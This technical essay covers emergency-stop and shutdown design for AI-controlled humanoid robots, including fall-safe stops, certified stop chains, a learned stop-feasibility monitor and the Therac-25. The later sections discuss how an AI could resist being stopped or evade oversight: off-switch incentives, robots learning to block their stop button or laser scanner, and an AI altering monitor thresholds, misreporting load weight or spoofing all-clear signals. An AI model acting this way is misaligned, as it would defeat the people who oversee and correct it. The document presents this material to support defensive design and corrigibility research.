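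Sitting down solves part of this problem. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 does this when it detects a person nearby. It can also stop or walk around the person, and a separate safety controller triggers the response. The robot signals with lights and sounds before it moves. Agility presented it on 15 September 2026 as its first humanoid for work near people without barriers. In May 2025, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a trade-show audience that no such "cooperatively safe" humanoids existed (Tech Briefs, 2025). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner.

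Once a robot is sitting stably, its motors can be switched off without causing a fall, so it is back in the kind of safe state that machinery standards assume. Sitting also makes any later fall less severe. Lowering the centre of mass of a 70 kg robot from 0.9 to 0.4 metres above the floor reduces the energy available for a fall from about 620 to 275 joules.

The robot still needs power, balance and free floor space to sit down. It would also get little work done if it sat whenever someone walked past, so it should probably stand still first and sit only if the person stays. Agility's announcement gives no failure rate for the manoeuvre, and customers will not get early access to Digit 5 until the first half of 2027. Claims Journal still rates legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar machines on wheels.

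Once a robot has started to fall, it can no longer sit down. David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told the Wall Street Journal that if the company's 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1, detects a fault such as an unresponsive knee, it first tries to recover its balance. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. This keeps the fall within a small area, whereas a robot that topples at full length can hit anyone within a distance equal to its height. But the robot has to fold with whatever joints still work, and a seized knee may tip it to one side. Reger described the design but gave no test results.

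An older version of the Digit robot uses its arms to slow its fall, according to New Equipment Digest's *Digit*. Outstretched arms may protect the robot, but they also widen the area in which it can hit someone. The arms can't slow the fall if the trigger has already disabled them.

Switching off a robot's arms when someone comes near its hands, while leaving its legs active, is risky if the robot is carrying something. Limp arms would drop a 15 kg box, possibly on someone's foot, and the sudden loss of weight would disturb the robot's balance. Brakes that lock the arms would avoid both problems, but locked arms can still trap a person against a shelf. Disabling the arms therefore suits a robot that is standing still with empty hands while a worker clears something in front of it. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, says that a robot that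 meets a person in an aisle should recognise the person and then "power off parts of it", but she does not specify which parts.

### Permanent disabling

Permanently disabling a robot prevents a restart but does not bring a moving robot safely to rest. A designer could install a fuse that permanently disconnects the motor drives when it blows, or have the safety controller erase the cryptographic keys that the drives need to accept commands. If either happened in mid-step, the robot would fall as it would in any other power cut. The fuse or key erasure should therefore be triggered only after an ordinary stop has lowered the robot safely.

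False trips also do far more damage if each one wrecks a robot. With persistent sensor errors and two-step confirmation, the monitor in the earlier example had about 0.003 false trips per robot per shift. At that rate, a warehouse with 100 robots would lose one every three or four shifts. Anyone who learned how to fake the trigger's input could destroy the whole fleet.

A fuse is also difficult to test because firing it burns it out. Staff can test a red button every morning by pressing it, but for a fuse they would have to rely on tests of samples and on electrical checks that don't fire the real one. Destroying the electronics might also destroy the records that investigators need to find out why the trigger fired.

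Erasing the keys seems better for a warehouse robot, because the manufacturer could inspect the robot and install new keys. Destroying hardware makes sense only if the owner would rather lose the robot than risk someone else using it, as with a military robot that an enemy might capture. Damaging the battery would be a bad way to destroy the hardware anywhere near people, since damaged lithium cells can catch fire.

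### The missing failure rate in the Siemens cell

Ding and colleagues wanted to find out how much of a humanoid's stop function can already be certified. They built everything outside the robot from certified components, so that any part they could not certify had to be in the robot. For comparison, they used a published Siemens design for an emergency stop on an ordinary machine. That design has the same three stages as their cell, and each stage has a dangerous failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour that would prevent a necessary stop.

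| Stage | Parts in the Siemens reference design | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 0.906 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Evaluation | Fail-safe controller with input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ |

The total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or roughly 15,500 years of continuous operation. Engineers calculate such figures from data on the parts. For the contactors, they use the number of switching cycles a contactor lasts, the share of its failures that are dangerous, and the share of those that the automatic checks detect, which is at least 99% in this design. They also account for the chance that both contactors fail for the same reason.

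The figures in the table follow ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems. Under another standard, IEC 62061, the total is higher, at 12.4 × 10⁻⁹, mainly because the figure for the contactors is about five times worse. Each total meets the strictest level its standard sets for machinery.

Instead of contactors, the humanoid cell has a radio link, a program on the robot that receives the stop message, and Unitree's own balance program. Nobody has established a dangerous failure rate for these parts. The rate for the whole cell is the sum of the rates of its stages, so it is unknown too, however good the light curtain is. The Siemens figures apply only to the parts in the reference design, so they can't supply the missing rates, and even the certified outer part of the cell would need its own calculation.

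The receiving program is written in a standard industrial programming language, so safety engineers can examine how it handles the message. But it runs on the G1's ordinary computer and must pass the command to a balance program whose behaviour under faults is unknown. Ding and colleagues locate the fail-passive gap at this hand-off. A laser scanner also stops the robot in front of obstacles, but they leave the scanner out of the safety case because they have not established its reliability or independence.

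In the worst case, stopping takes 1.1 seconds. About 1 second of that is time on the robot, and the team can measure this time but can't certify it.

The clearest test results come from interrupting the radio connection while the robot was moving. The team switched off the access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the network cable and stopped the safety controller, testing each interruption three times. In all 12 trials, the G1 came to a balanced stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, which fits the time limit on the radio link plus the measured stopping time. Twelve trials are far too few to reveal a rare failure, but they show that a humanoid can lose the signal without falling, whereas the earlier Digit fell.

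The test plan also included 20 to 30 trials each of someone entering the cell, or pressing the emergency stop, while the robot walked or handled the cube. The paper gives overall timings but no separate results for these situations. The team has not yet measured how often the system stops for no reason, how reliably it restarts after repeated stops, how many lost radio messages it can tolerate, or how stopping distance changes with walking speed. Until someone can characterise the balance program, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting how often the system triggers a stop, keeping the robot slow enough to recover its balance, and physically protecting people from a fall.

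### How far away people have to stay

The stopping time determines how far a light curtain has to be from the danger behind it. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such devices, gives the minimum distance as

$$S = K \times T + C$$

where $K$ is the speed at which the standard assumes a person approaches, $T$ is the time from detection to standstill, and $C$ allows for how far someone can reach through the curtain before it detects them. $K$ is 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person and 2,000 for a reaching hand. $C$ is $8(d - 14)$ millimetres, where $d$ is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects.

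With the cell's worst-case time of 1.1 seconds and, for illustration, a curtain that detects objects of 30 millimetres, the distance for a walking person is

$$S = 1{,}600 \times 1.1 + 8(30 - 14) = 1{,}760 + 128 = 1{,}888 \text{ mm}$$

or about 1.9 metres. The whole cell measures only 3 by 1.5 metres. If its open side is one of the long ones, the curtain has to stand about 40 centimetres in front of the cell even when the robot is right at the back. If the open side is a short one and the curtain stands at its edge, the robot has only about 1.1 metres of the cell's length left to work in. Ding and colleagues use the formula to justify mounting the curtain at an offset, although they give no final figure for $S$.

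This calculation assumes that the danger is stationary, but the robot may be walking towards the curtain. At 1.0 metre per second, it travels 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.5 metres if it then slows evenly over a second. This increases the total distance to about 2.5 metres. Ding and colleagues more cautiously assume that the robot moves at full speed for the whole 1.1 seconds, and then add the braking distance. With the same braking, the robot travels 1.6 metres and the total is about 3.5 metres, which is longer than the cell. They solve this by restricting where the robot may walk and how fast.

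Faster electronics would save at most 0.1 seconds, or 16 centimetres, even if they removed every delay before the robot starts to brake. If the robot always came to rest in 0.3 seconds instead of 1.0, the distance required for a stationary danger would drop from 1.9 metres to less than 0.8. But a designer can't count on the robot stopping that quickly, because the signal may arrive while it has one foot in the air. In the slowest of the communication-loss trials, the robot took 1.3 seconds to stop, which would require 2.2 metres.

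The distance therefore depends mostly on the uncertified part of the system, even though the curtain is certified and the formula is standard. The formula also doesn't account for a fall. A G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, so if it lost its balance while stopping, it could hit someone about 1.3 metres farther away.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

PRISM is the method that Sun and colleagues used to train their monitor, the network that estimates whether a stop would still succeed. In symbols, the network estimates

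$$V(x) = \Pr(\text{safe stop} \mid \text{the stop begins in state } x)$$

where the state $x$ describes the robot's condition at that instant, including its posture and movement. A safe stop means that the fallback controller brings the robot to its safe state within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving past its limit. The state is stoppable if $V(x)$ is at least a chosen threshold $\alpha$. The definition depends on the fallback controller, so a state that is unstoppable with one controller may be stoppable with a better one.

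Thousands of failed stops would destroy a real humanoid, so the team used a simulator. They had a G1 pick an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another place and release it. They then put the simulated robot into states from runs of this task, started the fallback controller in each, recorded whether the stop succeeded, and trained the network on the results.

Most moments in a run are easy to classify, so sampling them evenly wastes simulations. PRISM starts with three runs, finds where the network makes its largest errors, and samples those parts of the run more densely in the next three. After 17 such rounds, it had used 7,339 simulated stops, and the network recognised 87.9% of the unsafe states. With almost the same number of evenly spaced samples, a network recognised only 78.3%. Evenly spaced sampling needed 12,564 stops to reach 89.2%.

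In these simulations, the stop itself failed when started from about 28% of the states in the evenly sampled data. Most failures were collisions in which the legs stayed still but the upper body hit something. These happened because the fallback controller moves the arms to their final position without information about where the conveyor is.

A robot that has to reach over a conveyor can't avoid states from which it can't stop safely, and a monitor that stopped it before every one of them would keep it from doing its job. Sun and colleagues suggest improving the fallback controller, or adding another that first moves the robot to a state from which it can stop. In many cases, it might be enough to pull the arms back along the path they took. This would probably improve safety more than predicting the same collisions more accurately.

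When the team increased the floor's friction in the simulator, the share of unsafe states that the network detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. Feet that grip too well can't slip slightly as the robot brakes, so its forward motion tips it over. A monitor trained for one warehouse floor may therefore miss dangerous states on another.

### The choice of threshold

The threshold determines how the monitor trades missed dangers against unnecessary stops. Sun and colleagues tested six values in simulation, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe states:

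| Threshold $\alpha$ | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| 0.49 | 98.4% | 78.6% |
| 0.51 | 96.5% | 88.3% |
| 0.53 | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| 0.55 | 89.1% | 96.8% |
| 0.57 | 81.5% | 98.9% |

The results contradict the paper's rule. Under that rule, the monitor stops the robot when its estimate of success is below $\alpha$, so lowering $\alpha$ should cause fewer stops and let more unsafe states through. In the table, however, the lowest threshold catches the most unsafe states, probably because the network's output in this test measured danger instead of safety. The paper's plot of the scores over one run supports this explanation, since it treats positive values as unsafe. An engineer who combined the written rule with a threshold from the table could get a much more permissive monitor than intended. The text also gives the highest recognition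 rate as 99.73%, while the table gives 99.38%.

Changing the threshold by 0.10 takes the monitor from one extreme to the other, so even a small shift in its scores on a real robot could have a large effect. False trips are a problem at every setting. At 0.57, the monitor still mistakes about one safe state in 90 for an unsafe one, and the plotted run has about 7,500 steps. If 70% of those were safe and the monitor checked every step, it would raise about 60 false alarms. They would come in bursts, but one burst is enough to stop the robot.

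The team tested the monitor on five runs of a real G1 that were not in its training data. It recognised 94.1% of unsafe states but raised false alarms in 30.0% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues regard this caution as desirable because a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm. A network trained on evenly spaced samples from the same number of runs recognised slightly fewer unsafe states, 93.3%, but raised false alarms in only 22.7% of safe ones. PRISM's small advantage in detecting unsafe states could therefore come from a more cautious setting rather than a better ability to tell safe states from unsafe ones, although it used about 40% fewer samples.

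The team took states recorded on the physical robot, simulated a stop from each one, and used the results as the correct answers. The test therefore measured how well the network predicts the results of simulated stops from real starting states. It did not measure how often a physical G1 would stay on its feet. Connecting the monitor to the switch that starts a stop remains future work.

### Whether 99% is enough

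Sun and colleagues claim that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies safety integrity level (SIL) 2. SILs grade how reliably a safety function must work, with higher levels being stricter. The 99% threshold resembles the SIL 2 rule for functions that a machine needs no more than once a year, which requires fewer than one failure per 100 demands. For functions needed more often, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

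The second rule applies to a robot that reaches over a conveyor all day. Suppose the monitor misses 0.62% of unsafe states, as it does at its most cautious setting, and each miss counts as a dangerous failure. The robot could then enter an unsafe state at most once every 6,200 hours if it is to stay below one dangerous failure in a million hours. In the team's task, the risk rises every time the robot picks up or puts down an object. The monitor gets further chances to catch a danger as the robot moves, but it is likely to make similar errors in neighbouring states. The 94.1% on the real robot also falls short of the claimed 99%.

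To meet a SIL, engineers also have to show how often the sensors and the computer fail, how many of those failures the system detects, and how they have kept design errors out of the software. These can't be determined from a network's accuracy on a set of test states.

Caiwu Ding, Tao Cui and Lingyun Wang co-wrote both papers, and they are more cautious in the Siemens study. They accept there that a learned monitor could reduce the risk of a failed stop, but conclude that it does not by itself provide a certifiable argument about failure rates or fault detection. That seems the sounder judgement. PRISM could help a humanoid avoid stopping at some bad moments, but it can't supply the failure rate that the Siemens cell lacks.

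## Keeping the trigger out of the AI's reach

A dangerous failure rate covers only parts that wear out or break at random. It doesn't account for an AI with access to the trigger's settings, which could disable the trigger while every part still works. The AI must therefore not be able to change the monitor, its sensors, the stop signal, the power path or the reset. This applies even if the AI would never want to interfere, because a careless change does as much damage as a deliberate one.

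### The five parts in the warehouse robot

The monitor consists of a program and all the numbers it uses. An AI that raised the speed limit from 1.0 to 10 metres per second would disable the first rule without changing any code. The force rule is also vulnerable because it subtracts the weight of the load. If the planner supplies that weight and reports a 15 kg box as 30 kg, the robot can push with about 250 newtons before the monitor registers 100. The monitor should therefore weigh each box itself, using the wrist sensor. The planner has to update its map whenever someone moves a shelf, but the boundary of the permitted zone should be kept in a separate copy that the planner can't write to.

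The sensors should send their readings straight to the monitor, since an image that passes through the AI's computer can arrive late or altered. Even with a direct cable, the AI can change what is in the sensors' view. A robot that carries a tall box in front of its chest may block its own laser scanner, and turning its head moves the cameras. Access controls can't prevent this, so the monitor has to slow or stop the robot when a sensor's view is blocked.

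The stop signal travels from the monitor to whatever carries out the stop. If it passes through the AI's computer, a crash there can block it. An AI that can imitate the monitor's "all is well" signal is just as dangerous, because the robot would keep working after the monitor had failed.

The power path runs from the battery through the switches to the motor drives. The AI must be connected to the drives to move the robot. The drives therefore need a separate input that removes the motors' force whatever commands arrive through the AI's connection.

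The reset should require a person. This is harder to ensure around humanoids than around other machines, because humanoids have hands that can work human controls. A stopped robot can't reach the reset panel, but another robot in the same warehouse could press the button. Requiring a key that the supervisor carries would prevent this.

### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer, gave safety functions to the same software that ran the machine. Only eleven of these machines were in hospitals in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government records.

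The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built two earlier models with a French partner by adding a computer to machines that could work without one. The computer made the machines more convenient to use, and the hardware interlocks stayed in place. The Therac-20, for example, had independent circuits that monitored how the electron beam scanned, as well as mechanical interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware.

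The Therac-20 had related software faults, but nobody recognised them before the Therac-25 accidents because the Therac-20's interlocks had prevented injuries. Comparing the two machines is close to a natural experiment, although they also differed in other ways.

Testing was unlikely to find the faults. Several tasks in the program shared memory without proper coordination, so the result could depend on exactly when someone typed a correction. An official at the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, noted that the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

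The dose sensors also failed, because the concentrated beam saturated them and they indicated a low dose during an overdose. A wrist sensor on the warehouse robot could give its monitor a falsely low reading in the same way during a hard collision. The monitor should therefore treat a reading at the top of the sensor's range as a breach.

After the accidents, AECL added a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse of dangerous strength. Leveson and Turner conclude that designers should keep hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and that software should never have sole responsibility for safety. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's look back after 30 years, adds that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A contactor in the warehouse robot would be a software-controlled backup if the AI's computer supplied the current that holds it closed.

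### Four places to put the trigger

| Where the trigger runs | What it survives | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the AI's own program | Bad commands from the AI, while the program works | Almost nothing |
| In a separate process on the same computer | A crash of the AI's program | Some computing time |
| On a separate safety processor | A crash or takeover of the AI's computer | Extra hardware, wiring and certified software |
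| In a hardwired circuit | Any software fault | It can check only simple rules, and changing them takes tools |

A trigger inside the AI's program shares its memory, so one stray write can corrupt both, much as in the Therac-25.

A monitor that runs as a separate process has its own memory, which the operating system protects. But an AI program with administrator rights can end that process or rewrite its settings, and a planner that maintains its own computer may well have those rights. The AI can also use so much processor time that the monitor's checks come late. Ding and colleagues put the program that receives the stop message in a container, which separates it from other programs on the robot's computer but still relies on the same operating system and chip.

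A safety processor has its own memory, clock and power supply. NVIDIA's Halos comes fairly close to this by using a separate section of the main chip. The weak point is the connection to the AI's computer, since the two usually have to exchange some data. The safety processor should accept only a short list of fixed messages over that connection and receive new software through a port that isn't connected to the AI's computer.

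A hardwired circuit has no software to corrupt. It can compare the voltage from a wrist sensor with a fixed limit, but it can't detect a person in a camera image. The warehouse robot would probably need a safety processor to monitor speed, zone and distance, backed by hardwired circuits for force and the emergency stop.

### Removing torque without disconnecting the battery

In many machines, the switch at the end of the power path is electronic. A motor drive turns a steady power supply into precisely timed pulses, which make the magnetic field in the motor rotate. Safe torque off (STO) blocks these pulses. The battery stays connected, but the motor can no longer produce torque, the twisting force that moves a joint.

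*Safety concept*, from the drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, describes how safe torque off (STO) works. An external safety relay supplies a 24-volt signal to the drive. Pressing the emergency stop makes the relay disconnect the signal, and two channels inside the drive then block the pulses. The AI can keep sending speed commands over the data cable, but the drive can't carry them out. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, STO makes external contactors unnecessary for a category 0 stop, which saves money and shortens the response time. Schneider Electric's *STO* explains that the drive also prevents a restart after the stop.

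If a humanoid had separate safe torque off (STO) lines for its arms and legs, its safety processor could stop thrashing arms while the legs kept the robot standing, which a single battery switch can't do.

STO does not brake the motor, though, so on the legs it has the same effect as a power cut. A report on safe drives by DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains when the usual assumption that a machine without power is safe is wrong. The standard for safety-related controls covers the chain from the sensor to the part that switches the power, but not the motor. Leaving out the motor is reasonable as long as its failure can't hurt anyone. If the motor holds up a load, as on a vertical axis, its failure may drop the load, so engineers have to include the motor in the safety function and may need to add a mechanical brake.

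A humanoid's legs also hold up a load, so by the same reasoning their motors belong in the safety function. Brakes could keep the knees from buckling, but they would help less than on a vertical axis because a robot with locked knees can still topple.

DGUV also lists safe stop 1 and safe stop 2, the drive functions for stop categories 1 and 2. Safe stop 1 can apply STO after a fixed delay instead of waiting for the motor to stop.

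These functions act on individual motors, but a humanoid needs all its joints to balance. If the drive in a knee detected excess speed and switched itself off, the robot would probably fall. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* describes an alternative in which the drive only reports the violation and a higher-level safety controller brakes all the axes together. A humanoid needs this coordination, but this arrangement makes every joint depend on one controller and its wiring.

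### Signals that have to keep arriving

Like an emergency-stop button's circuit, the 24-volt signal stops the robot if a wire breaks. A frozen program is harder to handle because it may leave its output switched on, and the drive would then keep running with nothing monitoring the robot.

A watchdog timer solves this by requiring a signal that keeps changing. The monitor sends a pulse each time it completes a round of checks, and each pulse restarts a countdown in the watchdog, a small separate circuit. If the countdown reaches zero, the watchdog removes the 24-volt signal.

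Some watchdogs also reject pulses that arrive too early, because a program stuck in a short loop could send thousands of pulses a second, and a watchdog that checked only for late pulses would never react. If the warehouse monitor completed a round of checks every 10 milliseconds, for example, its watchdog might accept a pulse only between 8 and 12 milliseconds after the last one. The pulses also have to depend on the checks themselves, because a background timer in the same computer may keep sending pulses long after the checks have stopped.

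A regular pulse is easy to imitate, so some watchdogs send a different number each time and require the result of a calculation in return, which catches more accidental faults. An AI with a copy of the monitor's program could still calculate the answers, so the AI's computer should have no connection to the watchdog's input.

### Two stops on a wheeled robot

*NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot with two separate emergency stops. The University of Bonn robot has a humanlike upper body on a wheeled base and weighs about 140 kg. A person wearing a headset and an exoskeleton controls it from another room.

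A wireless button triggers a software stop, in which the arms and head hold their positions and the wheels lose power so that someone can push the robot away. A second button, on the robot itself, cuts battery power to every motor, every sensor and the main computer. This does not make the robot fall, because it has a wheeled base. Unlike the wireless button, the battery button does not depend on software or a radio link, but somebody has to be close enough to press it.

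The robot's arms have their own safety systems, which stop them after a hard knock, for instance. Competition rules didn't let the crew step in during a run, so the team changed the arms' built-in software to let a program restart them, provided that nobody had pressed the emergency stop. This guarded against what happened to a rival team, whose operator had to finish the last task with one arm because the robot's left arm could not recover from a collision. In the warehouse robot, however, the same change could let the AI's computer cancel a protective stop and repeat the movement that had caused it.

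The NimbRo robot also has a watchdog, but it is there to keep the robot working. If the main computer freezes, as it once did in testing, the watchdog restarts it. The robot is ready again in less than a minute, but a humanoid that lost its balance program for that long would fall.

### How much a second channel helps

A second way to stop a robot adds safety only if it doesn't fail together with the first. Suppose a channel, meaning the whole chain from sensor to power switch, has one dangerous failure per million hours that stays hidden until the next test, and staff test it once a year. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, gives the usual approximation for how often it fails when needed:

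$$P_1 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda T = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-6} \times 8{,}760 = 0.00438$$

Here $\lambda$ is the hourly rate of hidden dangerous failures and $T$ is the hours between tests. The factor of one half is included because a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average. The channel therefore fails on about 0.44% of demands. Lundteigen and Rausand prefer this measure in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD* for safety functions that rarely have to act, such as the trigger of a robot that breaks a rule once in 10,000 shifts.

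If either of two channels can stop the robot, the approximation becomes

$$P_2 \approx \tfrac{4}{3}P_1^2 + \beta P_1$$

where $\beta$ is the average share of one channel's failures that also affect all the others, in the definition that Lundteigen (2016) quotes. The factor of 4/3 allows for the fact that both channels are most likely to be dead late in the year, so their failures tend to overlap. The same method gives these results:

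| Arrangement | Shared failures | Time between tests | Demands that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | – | One year | 0.44% |
| Two channels, either can stop the robot | None | One year | 0.0026% |
| Two channels, either can stop the robot | 10% | One year | 0.046% |
| Three channels, any can stop the robot | 10% | One year | 0.044% |
| Three channels, two must agree | 10% | One year | 0.095% |
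| Two channels, either can stop the robot | 1% | One year | 0.0069% |
| One channel | – | One day | 0.0012% |

Two fully independent channels would both fail on only about 0.003% of stop demands. If 10% of failures affect both channels, the pair fails about 18 times as often, and shared causes account for about 94% of those failures. Adding a third channel then makes almost no difference, but cutting shared failures to 1% of all failures makes the pair fail nearly seven times less often. Requiring two of three channels to agree reduces false trips but about doubles missed stops compared with two channels that can each trigger a stop alone.

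At the breach rate given earlier, a warehouse with 100 robots working around the clock would have about 11 real breaches a year. A single channel per robot, tested yearly, would miss one about every 21 years. Two channels that share 10% of their failures would miss one about every 200 years, and two fully independent channels would miss one about every 3,600 years.

Daily testing gives even a single channel a very high calculated reliability, but a test finds only the faults it checks for. Interrupting the STO signal every morning tests only whether the drives respond, so it can't reveal that the camera software fails to recognise someone crouching behind a pallet.

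The share of common failures is also hard to know. Ding and colleagues use 10% as a cautious value for the ordinary emergency stop in their comparison. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), produced in a project for the petroleum industry, bases its values on operating experience. Humanoids are too new to have a comparable record.

Two channels can also share a design error. If both use the 3-metre distance, which assumes that people walk, both will react too late to someone who runs. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in what the software is supposed to do, not from coding errors. After one Therac-25 accident, AECL fixed a small switch and claimed this had improved safety by five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner suggest that the figure may have come from multiplying the failure probabilities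 of the switch and the other interlocks. The calculation left out the software, which they think may have mattered more than all the factors it included.

An AI that can write to both channels is another shared cause of failure. It has no constant failure rate to put into the formula, and adding more channels that it can write to would not help.

### What a humanoid's stop still shares with the AI

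Designers can make the decision to stop a humanoid largely independent of the AI. The stop is harder to separate, because the balance program has to carry it out. That program usually runs on the robot's main computer, which had no safety rating in the Siemens cell. The program also needs the joint sensors and the motion sensor in the torso, which the monitor uses for the speed rule. If the motion sensor froze, the monitor might miss excess speed, and the robot could fall during a stop that another rule had triggered.

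A second motion sensor for the monitor would be a cheap improvement. A second computer that ran only the monitor and the fallback controller would help more. It would control a switch that all commands to the joints passed through, so it could replace the AI's commands with its own. This computer would have to track the robot's posture constantly, because it might need to take over while one foot was in the air. It would also need safety-rated hardware. Ding and colleagues leave putting a certified controller on the robot to future work, even one that only receives the stop message. Both computers would still depend on the same battery, drives and motors, and a fault in the switch between them could make the robot fall.

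A hardwired timer could serve as a last resort if the second computer failed. When the watchdog stopped receiving pulses, it would start a timer that no software could stop and signal the balance program on the main computer to sit the robot down. After, say, five seconds, the timer would activate STO on every joint, as in a safe stop 1 with a fixed delay. The robot would go limp if it was already sitting, but it would fall if the AI had overridden the signal or the balance program had crashed.

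The timer therefore guarantees that powered movement ends, but the robot sometimes falls as a result. Until the timer runs out, nothing independent of the AI limits what it does, and a robot walking at 1.0 metre per second can cover five metres. A shorter delay would reduce that distance but leave the robot less time to sit down.

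## Whether the AI would resist being stopped

A humanoid's stop still relies on parts that the AI can affect. How much this matters depends on whether the AI would have a reason to interfere with them.

### How a goal creates a reason to avoid stops

An AI could try to avoid being stopped even without a survival instinct. Suppose the warehouse robot scores one point for each box it moves, and it moves one box a minute. A 20-minute stop would lose it 20 points, while spending a minute to prevent the stop would lose it only one. Preventing the stop would therefore raise its expected score whenever the chance of a stop was above 5%. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal while it is off. They add that a simple program just stops when someone presses the button.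 The problem arises only in a system capable enough to consider interfering with the stop.

A robot that learns by trial and error can acquire the same behaviour without reasoning about being stopped. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a robot that happens to block the way to its stop button during one attempt at a task. Nobody can interrupt that attempt, so it lasts longer and earns more reward, and the robot becomes more likely to repeat what it did. Hiding the button from the robot wouldn't help, because the robot only has to find that certain actions lead to longer attempts.

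A training program can deduct points only for the rule breaches it detects. Suppose the robot gains 5 points by taking a shortcut too close to a worker and loses 50 if the monitor records the breach. On average, the shortcut raises the robot's score if the monitor records fewer than one in ten such breaches. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to one in twenty, but it also doubles what the robot gains by preventing the monitor from recording a breach.

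A robot can learn to block its own laser scanner without any plan to deceive. If the monitor recorded fewer breaches whenever a tall box blocked the scanner, training would reward the robot for carrying boxes in front of it. Stopping the robot when its scanner is blocked also removes this reward.

Soares and colleagues reject penalties as a general solution for more capable systems, because a penalty for deception gives the system a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the designer's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build a system that has no reason to search for such loopholes.

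### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its planned action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

For example, the warehouse robot might be about to crush a pile of cartons that is probably rubbish but may be a customer's order. Suppose crushing the pile is worth +10 to the human if it is rubbish, which has probability 0.8, and −20 if it is an order, which has probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average, because the human blocks the action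 when it would do harm. The robot therefore does better by waiting, even though it is fairly confident that the pile is rubbish.

A human who makes the wrong choice with probability $e$ will sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. Waiting is then worth

$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1 - e) + 0.2 \times (-20) \times e = 8 - 12e$$

Waiting is worth more than 4 only if the human's error rate, $e$, is below one third. With a human who errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8. At 40% it is worth 3.2, so the robot would do better by bypassing the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

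A constant error rate is a simplification, because in the paper's own model people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### The right kind of uncertainty

The game assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human. A robot that scores a point per box does not meet this assumption, because it has no doubt about what counts as success. The human's choice must also depend on whether the action is good. If someone pressed the button at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would have no reason to accept the stop.

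Uncertainty gives an AI a reason to accept being stopped only if the AI is unsure whether it should be pursuing its goal. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it. The system would study both, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Similarly, a warehouse robot that doesn't know which aisle is faster has no reason to accept a stop unless it is also unsure whether it should be moving the boxes at all.

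The robot also needs the right degree of uncertainty. Suppose the probability that the pile is rubbish is 0.8, but the robot believes it is 0.99. The robot then estimates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1$e$, where $e$ is the human's error rate, so it will bypass any human who errs more than about 2% of the time. With a human who errs 10% of the time, it acts at once and gets 4 on average, when waiting would have got it 6.8. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar objection by Carey, who found that a robot with wrong initial beliefs about people's values or rationality may keep resisting correction.

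Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty about what people want makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A very unsure warehouse robot, for example, would ask about every carton. Designers therefore can't solve the problem of robots resisting shutdown by making them as unsure as possible.

The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and only then decide. The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. Garber and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. According to the summary in *The Oversight Game* (2025), they showed that private information can lead even a well-aligned AI to resist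 shutdown. Letting the two sides communicate a limited amount can make the AI defer less often.

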